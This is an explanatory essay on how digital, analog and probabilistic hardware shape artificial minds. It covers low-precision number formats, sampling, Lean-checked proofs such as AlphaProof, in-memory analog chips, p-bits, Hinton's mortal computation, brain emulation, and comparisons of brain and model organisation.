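A 4-bit number in this format can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or the negative of one of these. Small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, which lets the same few values represent very large or very small quantities. Choosing the factor well reduces the rounding error. Suppose the largest number in a block is 12 and another is 10. A factor of 2 turns the 12 into 6 and the 10 into 5. The format has no 5, so the chip stores 4 or 6, and the 10 comes back as 8 or 12. A factor of 3 turns the 12 into 4 and the 10 into 3.33, which rounds to 3 and comes back as 9. Agrusa and colleagues improved their results by choosing between two factors like these for each block.

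The largest single improvement came mostly from a better use of randomness. The chip mixes the numbers in a block in a partly random way, then rounds them and corrects the scale, instead of rounding each number at random. Both methods are right on average, but this one makes smaller errors. It mattered most for the gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight.

The need for more precise layers appeared late, after the 8-billion-weight model had trained normally on hundreds of billions of tokens and then failed. The ranking of the methods also did not settle until well after 150 billion tokens. Short tests of low precision can therefore be misleading. So far, better rounding methods have not removed the need for some precise layers in models of this size, though nobody has shown that the final layers must always stay at 16 bits.

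### Choosing the next word

A trained model's final layer gives every possible next token a probability, and an ordinary program chooses a token. Suppose the probabilities are 60 per cent for "cat", 30 per cent for "dog" and 10 per cent for "fox". The program generates a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "cat" if the number is below 0.6, "dog" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "fox" otherwise.

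The user can change how often the program picks less likely words by adjusting a setting called temperature. The program divides the scores by the temperature before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, so the three words get 78, 20 and 2 per cent. At a temperature close to 0, the program almost always picks the most likely word.

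These random numbers usually come from an exact calculation. The program starts from a number called a seed and applies a fixed rule, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Ordinary digital hardware therefore imitates randomness, unlike chips whose parts are physically random. A model may still give different answers with the same seed, because servers don't always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly.

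### Exact tools and proof checkers

Sampling lets a model make many attempts at a problem, which is most useful when there is a reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. For a long multiplication, the model can instead write and run a short program. The processor then does the multiplication exactly, and the remaining risk is that the model wrote the wrong program.

Proof checkers do something similar for mathematics. Lean, a widely used one, accepts a proof only if every step follows from a fixed set of logical rules. The proof has to be in Lean's formal language, which is tedious for people to write.

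An exact checker can make a very unreliable source useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 1 of 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 is correct is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The checker then picks out the correct one. A majority vote of the kind von Neumann studied would fail here, because it works only when most of the copies are right.

However, the checker has to be extremely reliable. Of 10,000 attempts by the same model, about 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. A checker that accepts 1 per cent of wrong proofs would let through 99, so about half the accepted proofs would be wrong. A careful human referee could easily make that many mistakes when reading thousands of long proofs. A digital chip can apply the rules for billions of steps with almost no risk of a hardware error, though the checking program could contain a bug.

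In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in Nature in November 2025, a neural network suggests steps in a proof and Lean checks them. The network learned by attempting millions of formal problems, with the results of Lean's checks as the training signal. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some proofs took up to three days, while human contestants had nine hours in total.

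Lean verified AlphaProof's three proofs, but it could not check whether they answered the original questions, which people had translated from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. If a translator had written "greater than" instead of "at least", Lean might have accepted a valid proof of a different statement. Any system that translates its own problems has the same weakness, which becomes more serious as the statements get longer.

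Language models can do well at mathematics without a proof checker. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary English, within the contestants' time limit, and earned a gold-medal score. But human graders had to check its proofs.

### Does the mixture come from the hardware?

These mixtures may reflect how people build and train language models rather than the digital substrate. For the addition pathways, this is largely true. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns repeating every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in transformers, in recurrent networks and in older systems that only learn a list of numbers for each word. The same patterns appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, so they evidently come largely from how people write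 numbers.

A model can have these repeating patterns without having usable remainders. Fu and colleagues trained several networks, each with about 300 million weights, on the same 10 billion tokens. They then tested whether a simple program could read a number's last digit from the network's representation of that number. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85 and a newer kind of recurrent network scored 78. The LSTM, an older kind, did no better than guessing, although its repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

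All these networks ran on digital hardware, so the hardware can't explain the difference between them. Its ability to add exactly did not make any of these models add exactly. Architecture mattered, since the LSTM improved once the researchers added connections that bypass its layers. The data and the training method also mattered. In models trained only on addition, even how numbers were split into tokens affected whether circular representations appeared.

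The objection about engineering convenience is much weaker for low-precision training. Engineers use low precision because numbers with fewer bits need smaller multipliers, less memory and less capacity in a chip's connections, so the convenience comes from the hardware. Digital hardware also lets them use 4 bits in one layer, 16 in the next and 32 for the running total. A brain can't easily do the same, because getting extra precision from noisy neurons requires so much averaging.

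Both a mathematician with a laptop and a digital mind can combine fallible ideas with an exact checker, but the digital mind can pass results between the two faster. AlphaProof could learn from Lean's checks of its attempts at millions of problems, while a person who spent ten minutes on each problem would need about 19 years of continuous work to attempt one million.

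## Analog and probabilistic chips, and the value of exact copies

A digital chip stores its numbers apart from the circuits that multiply them, and it gives the same result every time. Engineers are developing chips that lack one or both of these features. Some multiply numbers inside the memory that holds them, and others use electrical noise to generate random bits. If such chips replaced today's accelerators, artificial minds might lose much of what distinguishes them from brains, including the ability to make exact copies of what they know.

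### Multiplying with voltages and currents

In-memory computing does arithmetic in the same devices that store the numbers. In the common analog version, each device is a resistor with an adjustable conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up. An array of these devices can therefore multiply and add, and these operations make up most of the computation in a neural network.

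Suppose an array has two rows and two columns. The voltages on the rows represent the input, and the conductances, in microsiemens, represent the weights.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 | 30 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 40 | 20 |
| Current out, in microamps | 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 | 0.2 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 8 |

The currents (6, 8) are the input vector (0.2, 0.1) multiplied by the matrix of weights. A digital chip would fetch four weights, multiply four times and add twice. The array does all the arithmetic at once, and the weights stay in place, as synaptic strengths do. A conductance can't be negative, so designers usually represent each weight with two devices and subtract one current from the other.

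### Where noise and conversion take back the savings

The result is only as accurate as the conductances. If the device that should have 40 microsiemens has 42, column 1 carries 6.2 microamps instead of 6, an error of about 3 per cent. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, explain that a chip writes a weight by repeatedly adjusting a device and measuring it, which always leaves some error. Each reading then adds noise, and in some materials the conductance falls over time. More precise analog circuits need exponentially more power and space, which is why Sarpeshkar argues for mixing analog and digital.

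The array also has to exchange numbers with digital circuits. In *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) describe an "ADC wall", where analog-to-digital converters can use more energy and space than the analog computation itself. The two-by-two array needs two conversions in and two out for only four multiplications. A 64-by-64 array does 4,096 multiplications with 128 conversions, or 32 multiplications per conversion. A 512-by-512 array does 256 per conversion, but its longer wires lose more voltage, which makes the result less accurate.

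Another weakness of analog chips, Ulmann and colleagues note, is that changing the weights takes a lot of energy and time and gradually wears the devices out. An analog chip therefore works best when every weight in the model has its own device and the weights rarely change. This still leaves a large use for analog chips, because running a trained model does not change its weights and can account for more than 90 per cent of the model's total energy and cost.

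### Language models on analog hardware

Büchel and colleagues at IBM tested whether language models could tolerate this noise. They simulated the models' performance on a 64-core analog chip, using noise figures from the real chip. The table shows the results for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model.

| Version of the model | Average on nine tests | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original, without noise | 70.0 | 79.9 |
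| Original, with the chip's noise | 62.0 | 58.5 |
| Adapted, with the chip's noise | 66.2 | 71.4 |
| Adapted, with 4-bit digital weights and no noise | 66.6 | 71.3 |

To adapt the model, the team added random noise to its weights during training and clipped the largest weights after every step. Clipping helped more than adding noise. If one weight in a column is 10 and most are near 1, the chip uses its highest conductance for the 10. The others get about a tenth of the range, where the chip's noise is large compared with the signal. Clipping the 10 to 4 gives them about a quarter of the range.

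The adapted model did equally well with 4-bit weights, which digital accelerators already support. Any advantage of analog hardware therefore has to come from speed and energy use, which Büchel and colleagues did not measure. They cite an estimate that stacked analog arrays could be up to 1,000 times as energy-efficient as graphics processors for mixture-of-experts models.

*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports a case in which noise did more damage. An 8-billion-weight Llama model got only 38 per cent right on a reasoning task under analog noise. Further training raised this to 71 per cent, still about 15 points below the digital version's score.

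Physical demonstrations have used much smaller networks. When Büchel and colleagues wrote their paper, engineers had validated similar training methods on analog chips only for networks with fewer than 50 million weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) also cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a small transformer, on an analog chip.

IBM's design leaves attention to digital circuits. The keys and values in the cache change with every token, so writing them to adjustable resistors would be slow and would wear the devices out. Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2024), in *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models*, designed a different array for them. It stores each number as charge on a tiny capacitor, which takes about 10 nanoseconds to write. Attention then works as follows:

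1. The query enters an array of stored keys as electrical pulses, with longer pulses for larger numbers.
2. Current flows through each device for as long as its pulse lasts. The charge that collects on each wire measures how well one key matches the query.
3. A circuit turns each positive match into a new pulse of proportional length and drops the negative ones. This replaces softmax, which is hard to do with analog circuits.
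4. The new pulses enter an array of stored values, and a digital counter measures the result.

The matches stay analog between the two arrays, so the design avoids the most energy-intensive conversions to digital. In simulation, attention took 65 nanoseconds per token, and each attention head used 6.1 nanojoules. About two-thirds of that energy went to digital control and routing. On a real NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, attention took 300 times as long and used 90,000 times as much energy.

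That comparison probably overstates the analog design's advantage. The graphics card took about 20 microseconds per token, but at its memory speed, reading the cache should take only about 3. Most of the time probably went on overheads such as starting each operation, which a card serving many users could spread among them. Spreading them might make the analog advantage about six times smaller, but it would still be very large. The comparison also covers only attention, and other parts of the model would limit the total saving.

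Leroux and colleagues also simulated the accuracy of an analog version of the 124-million-weight model GPT-2. It came close to the original on most tests, but on one that involves predicting a word from a longer passage, its accuracy was 28 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the original.

Its memory also fades, because the capacitors leak. At the simulated speed, the oldest of 1,024 keys would keep about 85 per cent of its charge, but at 96 tokens a second, a key would lose most of its charge before the next token arrived. Leroux and colleagues suggest using transistors made from other materials, which can hold the charge for up to several seconds.

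### How random bits draw samples

Analog arrays have to tolerate noise, but programs that generate text or images need randomness, which digital chips have to imitate. A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, supplies it physically. It switches between +1 and −1 at random, and its input controls how often it is in each state. For an input I, the probability of +1 is:

1 / (1 + e^(−2I))

An input of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 88 per cent, and −1 gives 12 per cent.

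Connected p-bits can draw samples from a probability distribution. Suppose two p-bits, A and B, take turns updating, each using the other's current state as input. At each update, the p-bit has an 88 per cent chance of matching the other. In the long run, both are +1 in 44 per cent of samples, both are −1 in another 44 per cent, and each of the two mixed states occurs in 6 per cent. A stronger connection would make them agree more often.

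A larger network can represent a black-and-white picture. Some p-bits stand for pixels, and the rest help capture the relationships between those pixels. Training adjusts the network's connections until the patterns it produces most often resemble the training pictures.

Such networks easily get stuck on one kind of picture. To change from a shoe to a shirt a few pixels at a time, a network has to pass through pictures that look like neither. If these are e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times less likely than the shoe, the network rarely reaches the shirt. If they are e²⁰ (about 485 million) times less likely, it almost never does. The better the network represents distinct kinds of picture, the longer it takes to move between them.

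### Extropic's energy claim

In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using a chain of networks. Each network removes some of the noise, like a step in a diffusion model, so no single network has to represent everything. Six of the seven researchers work for Extropic, a company developing chips based on p-bits.

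They estimate that their design could match a graphics processor's image quality with about 10,000 times less energy. The estimate multiplies the number of networks in the chain by the rounds of updates, the p-bits in each network and the energy per update. With eight networks, 250 rounds, 4,900 p-bits and 2 femtojoules per update, one image takes:

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 femtojoules ≈ 20 nanojoules

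The task was to generate tiny black-and-white pictures of clothes like those in Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset. Extropic built the circuit that produces random bits and measured its response to different inputs and its speed, about 100 nanoseconds per independent bit. The researchers simulated the rest of the system on graphics processors and calculated its energy use from physical models. They assumed that the graphics processor used for comparison always reached its manufacturer's advertised efficiency, which favoured the graphics processor.

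The main doubt is whether the saving would hold on harder tasks. For small colour photographs, Jelinčič and colleagues added an ordinary neural network to translate between pictures and p-bits. The combined system matched a conventional image generator while using a neural network about a tenth the size. This cut the estimated energy use about tenfold, far short of 10,000-fold, because the neural network still used most of the energy. In 2026, a test chip supplied random bits for some small calculations, and the results agreed with software, but this did not test the energy claim. A convincing test would compare a complete chip with a modern image generator running on an efficiently used accelerator.

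*From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) similarly proposes alternating between a neural network on a graphics processor and a probabilistic computer. Existing diffusion models do most of their computation in the neural network and keep the random step simple. The paper describes this as a choice that depends on the hardware. If hardware could generate random bits fast enough, the random step could sample related pixels together instead of separately, leaving less for the neural network to do.

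### Mortal computation

The possible energy savings are large, so it is important to know how valuable exactness is. In an October 2023 lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton described digital models as immortal because people can run exactly the same model on new hardware when the old hardware fails. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing.

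The alternative is a low-power analog chip that learns to use its own irregularities. If one device lets through 10 per cent too much current, learning can compensate by giving it a lower setting, without anyone having to identify the fault. That setting would be wrong on another chip, so what the first chip has learned is lost when it fails. Hinton calls this mortal computation. The size of the energy saving is uncertain, and *Mortal Computation* (2023) still lists how to measure such a computer's efficiency as an open question.

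Mortal chips also need a way to learn. Hinton considered backpropagation much more scalable than any method yet found for analog hardware. But backpropagation needs an accurate account of how each part affects the output, and differences between devices distort that account. Ulmann and colleagues describe an alternative called equilibrium propagation, in which the chip settles on an answer twice, first running freely and then with a weak signal pushing its output towards the right answer.

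The chip then adjusts each device's conductance according to the voltage across that device in each of the two runs. Suppose the voltage rises from 0.50 in the first run to 0.52 in the second. A better answer involves a higher voltage there, so the chip lowers the conductance in proportion to 0.52² − 0.50², or 0.0204. The adjustment doesn't require knowing the conductance of any other device. This suits mortal hardware, but it doesn't make what the chip has learned any easier to move to another chip.

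### Pooling what copies learn

Exact copies can learn separately and combine the results. Suppose two copies of a model both start with weights of (1, 1). One reads medical texts, and training produces a proposed weight change of (+0.2, 0). The other reads legal texts and gets a proposed change of (0, −0.4). Both copies apply the average, (+0.1, −0.2), and continue from (1.1, 0.8), so each has learned from texts that only the other read.

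Averaging works because each weight has the same function in both copies. If two mortal chips learned separately, a device on one might help to recognise cats while the corresponding device on the other helped to recognise dogs, and averaging their settings would spoil both. Hinton argued that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person because thousands of copies pool what they learn.

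This explains training well, but in everyday use the copies' weights normally stay fixed, so what one copy learns in a conversation doesn't reach the others. Even in training, adding copies brings diminishing returns. If each copy gives a noisy estimate of the best change to the weights, averaging 1,000 independent estimates reduces the noise only about 32-fold.

A single exchange can still carry a lot of data. Sharing a change to every weight in a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights means sending 1.6 trillion bits, which a 400-gigabit-per-second network link could carry in 4 seconds. Speech carries about 39 bits a second by the higher of the estimates given earlier, so a person would have to talk nonstop for about 1,300 years to convey as much.

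The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful knowledge. Many of the bits in an update are redundant or describe tiny changes, and each weight can hold only about 3.6 retrievable bits. At that rate, the exchange would still carry as much information as nearly 300 years of speech. A short sentence can also change a great deal in a listener who already knows the subject. But people cannot send the changes in their synapses directly, however much time they have.

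Exact copies also make a model easier to test, because a problem found in one copy will be in all of them. In the IBM simulations, the original Phi-3-mini refused 82 per cent of harmful requests, but with noise on its weights it refused 73 per cent on average. The noisy figure varied by about 7 points between simulated chips, so testing only one analog chip could give a misleading idea of how others would behave. Adaptation reduced this variation to about 2.5 points.

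### Learning from another network's outputs

If networks can't exchange weights, one can learn by imitating another's outputs, a method called distillation. Suppose a trained network, the teacher, receives a picture of a wolf and outputs probabilities of 80 per cent for wolf, 19 for dog and 1 for salmon. A new network, the student, trains until its probabilities match. It learns that the picture shows a wolf and that wolves look more like dogs than like salmon, which the label "wolf" alone would not reveal. The two networks can have different weights, architectures or hardware.

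Hinton saw this kind of education as the way to pass on knowledge held on mortal hardware, and he called it slow and painful. Büchel and colleagues' use of distillation to adapt Phi-3-mini gives a rough idea of the work involved. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, and the new version learned to reproduce its predictions. Training took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors, while copying the original's weights, about 8 gigabytes, would take seconds. The new version started from those weights and had to learn to tolerate noise, so the training time doesn't directly measure how long it takes to pass on knowledge to a blank network.

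People teach each other through an even narrower channel. A student network can learn from the teacher's probability for every possible answer, but a human student usually hears only the answer and perhaps an explanation. A good explanation, though, can save the student from needing billions of examples.

### Could someone copy an analog chip?

The gears to ascension (2023), a contributor to LessWrong, replied in *Hinton* that people could probably copy an analog chip more accurately than by distillation alone. They could scan the chip, use a trained program to convert the measurements into settings for another chip, and then correct the remaining errors by distillation. The copy would not be exact, but it might be good enough.

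IBM's results give this reply some support, since writing weights to an analog chip already involves measuring each device. The adapted Phi-3-mini averaged 68.4 without weight noise and 66.2 with it, so an imperfect transfer lowered the score by only about two points. Ulmann and colleagues are more pessimistic and say a network needs at least some further training on the particular chip that will run it. Büchel and colleagues instead trained one version to work across many simulated patterns of noise, but only tests on many real chips could show whether that is enough.

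A compromise is to share most of a model and train only a small part for each chip. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept a model's main weights fixed on analog arrays and trained a small set of additional weights to suit both the task and the hardware. People could then keep an exact digital copy of the main weights, and only the additional weights would be specific to one chip.

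These examples are easier than Hinton's because the weights started as digital numbers. A chip that learned from the beginning with its own quirks might depend on properties nobody thought to measure, such as how its current-voltage curve bends at high voltage, and copying only the conductances would miss them. How mortal a computation is therefore depends on how much it relies on the peculiarities of one chip.

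The gears to ascension also pointed out that most of the benefit might come from putting memory and processing together, which doesn't require mortality. Digital circuits can do this too, and their weights remain easy to copy. The disadvantage is density. Büchel and colleagues explain that the fast memory on ordinary chips takes up a lot of space per bit and has almost stopped shrinking.

### The energy cost of wires

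Jacob Cannell, who writes about the efficiency of brains and computers, argues that engineers have a physical reason to put memory where it is used: moving a bit along a wire takes energy in proportion to the distance. On a flat surface, the distance to a typical memory cell grows with the square root of the number of cells. A memory with 100 times as many cells is about ten times as wide, so each fetch uses about ten times as much wire energy. Smaller transistors don't help much, because moving a bit along a millimetre of wire still takes about the same energy.

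The connection to outside memory has a similar problem. A chip with four times the area has room for four times as many arithmetic units, but its edge, where much of the data enters, is only twice as long. If each unit has its own memory, the capacity to read data also grows fourfold. Cannell concludes that a parallel procedure can be more efficient even if it takes more operations, as long as it uses nearby memory. His argument is about where memory sits, and is not a reason to imitate other details of neurons.

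Accelerators reduce this energy use by batching, which divides the wire energy of each fetch among many users. Cannell replies that large batches cause delays, which matter in uses such as self-driving cars. A car has to respond to its cameras immediately and can't wait to be batched with hundreds of others. His argument is therefore stronger for robots and personal devices than for data centres.

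Chips with local memory still need wires because signals have to travel, as they do in the cortex. Engineers can also shorten the distances by stacking memory in layers, or use light for longer connections, though converting signals to light and back takes energy.

Another objection is that the amount of memory a task needs depends on how many steps there is time for. A chip that had to find the sine of a 32-bit number almost instantly could look it up in a table of 4.3 billion entries, which would take about 17 gigabytes at four bytes each. With time for a few dozen steps, it could calculate the sine from a short formula and a handful of stored numbers. The brain's large local memory may therefore partly reflect its slowness, and a faster machine might save energy in its wires by calculating more and storing less.

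Nobody knows how much of intelligence can trade stored knowledge for faster calculation. Recognising a face may need a large store of learned detail however many steps are available, while planning might benefit more from fast calculation. An engineer could combine a large parallel processor that has its own local memory with a small, fast serial processor for tasks that need long sequences of steps.

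## Whether human and artificial minds end up organised alike

Hardware affects the design of digital minds mainly by making some operations inefficient, but designs that use those operations are still possible. A general-purpose computer can imitate any machine whose workings someone can write down as a procedure. With enough memory and time, a programmer could perhaps give a digital mind exactly the organisation of a human one. If so, differences in hardware would not force the two kinds of mind to be organised differently.

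### The imitation objection

The objection rests on Turing's proof that one computing machine can imitate another. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth explains that laptops and AI servers approximate Turing's universal machine, within limits of time and memory. He calls this kind of computation "substrate flexible" rather than substrate independent, because nobody could make a working computer out of cheese.

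Hardware affects how a mind is organised through the limits on time and memory. Suppose two programs do the same job equally well, but program A does a million additions and fetches 10 numbers from main memory, while program B does 1,000 additions and 1,000 fetches. With the figures given earlier for a chip, 20 femtojoules per addition and 1.3 nanojoules per fetch, A uses about 33 nanojoules and B about 1,300. On a machine where a fetch used the same energy as an addition, A would use 20 nanojoules and B only 0.04. Either machine can run either program, but a designer who wants to save energy will choose A for the chip and B for the other machine.

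Limited resources favour efficient designs only when there is pressure to economise. Evolution selected for economy because animals can starve, and AI companies economise because they pay for chips and electricity. A researcher with a large grant can build something wasteful. The reply to the objection therefore covers only which minds people will build in large numbers, and doesn't settle which minds could exist.

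Language models are already an imitation, since their networks are largely based on ideas about neurons but run on digital chips. This became practical because those chips multiply matrices so efficiently.

### Could a brain run digital code?

Philosophers have had a similar argument about brains. Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that people think in a "language of thought", a digital code that the brain processes much as an ordinary computer does. Neurons don't look like such a computer, but some defenders of Fodor's theory answered that neuroscience shows only how the brain implements the code, just as a study of transistors would show how a computer implements a spreadsheet.

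Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, rejects that answer. He adds a level, architecture, between the algorithm and the hardware in the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for analysing computing systems. A system can follow an algorithm only if it has a suitable architecture, and different kinds of representation need different architectures. Evidence about the brain's architecture is therefore also evidence about what kind of representation the brain could be using.

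One architecture can implement another only if the hardware contains the working parts of the imitated one, which limits how much the possibility of imitation can explain. Piccinini says that to use digital code, the brain would need a limited number of types of state that it could reliably tell apart and string together in a definite order. He argues that neural signals don't meet these conditions because they are mostly graded. The strongest version of Fodor's theory needs stored programs as well as digital code, and those programs must be separate from the processors that run them.

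Sorting things into categories would not be enough to make a nervous system digital. For example, walking, jogging and running are distinct actions, but a nervous system can produce them with different circuits, without using digits. Piccinini concludes that some human thought is language-like, but that neurons process it in a nondigital form.

People can imitate a digital computer with pencil and paper, but only slowly and unreliably. Chips are much better at imitating brains than brains are at imitating chips, so brain emulation is the harder test of the claim that a mind's organisation depends on how easily its hardware performs different operations.

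### Copying a whole brain

Whole-brain emulation would reproduce a particular brain on a computer, neuron by neuron. The best-known attempt at this scale models the fruit fly. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the wiring to simulate more than 125,000 of these neurons, giving them all the same simple rule for adding up inputs and firing. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts also became active.

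The result shows that an ordinary computer can simulate a brain's wiring and reproduce at least some behaviour correctly. The simulation is still far from a complete fly, because it leaves out learning and the chemical signals that act outside synapses.

A human brain would be much harder to fit. The program has to record each synapse's strength and the neuron it leads to. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes 37 bits and the strength takes about 4.7, so 100 trillion synapses need roughly 520 terabytes. That would fill about 1,800 Rubin chips, which could draw up to 4.5 megawatts, about 225,000 times as much as a brain uses. Cleverer coding could shorten the addresses, since many connections are local, but a brain needs no addresses because its axons lead to the right places.

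The chips would also be idle most of the time. If neurons fire once a second on average, and the program fetches a neuron's connections only when that neuron fires, the program uses little more than 1 per cent of the memory bandwidth. Running the emulation faster than a real brain would make better use of the chips, provided they could exchange spikes quickly enough. Someone who wanted a capable mind rather than a copy of a particular person would have good reason to organise it differently.

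Deciding what a copy must include is harder. *The Giant Hippocampus*, by the independent researcher Jaeho Seol (2026), describes a study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and games consoles. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not other games. These looked like "Donkey Kong" transistors, but they performed general operations that the other games didn't use. None of the methods recovered the chip's main functional parts.

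Seol uses this study to argue that a wiring diagram doesn't explain what a system computes. The study is more encouraging for emulation than he suggests. The simulated chip ran its games correctly without anyone needing to explain how, because engineers know exactly what a transistor does. Biologists have had a cellular map of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 but still can't fully explain how it turns sensation into behaviour. They know the worm's wiring much better than the properties of its neurons and synapses.

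Seth doubts that a neuron's function can be separated from its biology. He cites a finding by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that some neurons apparently fire to clear waste from their metabolism, and says a perfect silicon replacement would need a metabolism of its own. That requirement seems too strong if the aim is only to reproduce the spikes, because a program could calculate how much waste had built up and produce a spike at the right moment. But his example does show that a wiring diagram leaves out things that affect the signals, and nobody knows how many there are.

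### Creatures that think with light

One argument that they will differ is that a mind's organisation depends on what its hardware makes easy. In *The hardware is the software*, Lavdevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) imagine deep-sea creatures called Lasans whose ancestors evolved the ability to produce and detect laser light. Light carries information over long distances far more efficiently than axons do, so a Lasan brain would be less constrained by the energy needed for communication, which accounts for most of the human cortex's energy use. Lasans might also use light both to think and to talk to each other.

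The physicists expect that intelligence would still evolve to help an animal predict its surroundings and move through them, and that the structure of Lasan thought would still follow from the physics behind it. They want neuroscientists to separate the principles of intelligence that would hold in any substrate from solutions that suit only cells.

Their practical complaint is that some engineers copy biology too literally, which they compare to translating a book word by word. Many brain-inspired chips force their circuits to behave like an idealised neuron, which takes complicated electronics and reduces efficiency. The silicon retina, an early success, avoided this by following both biology and semiconductor physics, since human retinas respond to light roughly logarithmically and transistors can naturally do the same. The chip handled a wide range of brightness and, as a by-product,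 sharpened edges.

Lavdevant and colleagues also point to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which won with an algorithm that suited its special-purpose chips and was not very brain-like. But they accept that some ideas from the study of brains have transferred well, above all the idea that large networks of simple connected units can be intelligent. They think such ideas transfer because the ideas don't depend on the details of cells.

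The paper is an opinion piece, and its authors include inventors with patent filings on brain-inspired hardware. The Lasans illustrate the argument but do not test it. The argument also has a gap between its two halves. If evolution on any planet must solve the same problem of predicting and moving, that shared problem could matter more than the physics, and Lasan thought might differ from ours only in how the creatures carry it out.

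### Uniform models and a specialised cortex

Seol contrasts the layers of the cortex with those of a transformer. The cortex has six layers of cells, whose proportions vary from area to area. The primary visual area has a dense fourth layer, which he links to encoding space, while an area that detects motion has thick fifth and sixth layers for combining signals over time and sending them far away. A transformer repeats the same kind of layer, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, does so 96 times. Engineers later used much the same design for images and then for sound. For images, they cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and processed them like words.

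He considers this uniformity a mistake and blames it on the hardware lottery. He doesn't count even mixture-of-experts models as diverse, because the experts all have the same structure. He compares the transformer to the hippocampus, which links items into sequences and episodes, and proposes systems that combine it with differently structured modules for vision, hearing, working memory and control.

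His best evidence is the convolutional network, an older design for images in which each unit looks at a small neighbourhood. It reached strong results with a fraction of the data later designs needed, because its structure contained an assumption about how images work. But built-in structure is most useful when experience is scarce, which suggests that scarcity, rather than the substrate, may explain why brains have specialised areas. A child sees far less text than a language model reads, so brains might need these areas even if they were made of silicon.

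The contrast between varied brain areas and uniform model layers is also less sharp than it looks. Cortical areas share a basic columnar pattern, and newer language models are not entirely uniform. Qwen3.6-27B mixes two kinds of layer, and DeepSeek has added lookup tables to a transformer. Engineers made these changes largely to save memory and computation, so hardware has pushed models towards variety, though of a different kind from the brain's. Blocks that start out identical can also learn different jobs, which can't be seen from the wiring alone.

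### Matching signals in models and brains

The case for likeness comes from what trained networks contain. In 2025, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings of electrical activity in the brains of four patients during about 100 hours of everyday conversation. They fed the same speech to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and fitted a linear formula that predicted the brain signals from the model's internal numbers. The formula also worked on conversations left out of the fitting. Whisper's representations of speech sounds predicted activity best in areas for hearing and moving the mouth, while its representations of words predicted it best in higher language areas.

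Adrien Doerig and colleagues found a similar match for vision in the same year. A language model's representations of photo captions helped predict activity in people's visual areas as they looked at the photos.

These results are striking but weak evidence of shared organisation. A mercury thermometer and a digital one predict each other's readings almost perfectly because both respond to the same temperature. Similarly, Whisper and a listener's brain respond to the same words. A fitted formula can use any information they share, even if they store it differently and do different things with it. To compare organisation, researchers need to find out which parts of each system use the information and how changing that information affects the system.

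### Looking for a workspace in Claude

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) is a study of this kind. It builds on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel, plus a shared workspace of limited capacity. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to all the processors, so a person can report it, reason with it and apply it to a new task. In the paper's examples, people adjust their posture without noticing, but they can describe and change a plan about where to go shopping.

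Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with the patterns of activity that make the model ready to say a particular word. If *h* is the list of numbers at one token in some middle layer, and *h*_final is the list in the last layer at that token or a later one, they calculated

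J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

over many positions in 1,000 texts. J says how a small change in the middle layer typically changes the end result. Multiplying it by the current list, and then applying the model's usual last step, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary.

If strengthening a pattern makes "Spanish" more likely later on in nearly every text, the model can probably put that pattern into words whenever necessary. Averaging excludes patterns that make "Spanish" more likely in one text and less likely in another, because those effects cancel. The team used the name J-space for combinations of a few of the patterns it found.

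They had selected these patterns only for being easy to say, but the model also used them in reasoning it did not write down. When it had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the J-space in that order. When it had to say how many legs an ant has, replacing "ant" with "spider" inside the J-space changed the answer from 6 to 8.

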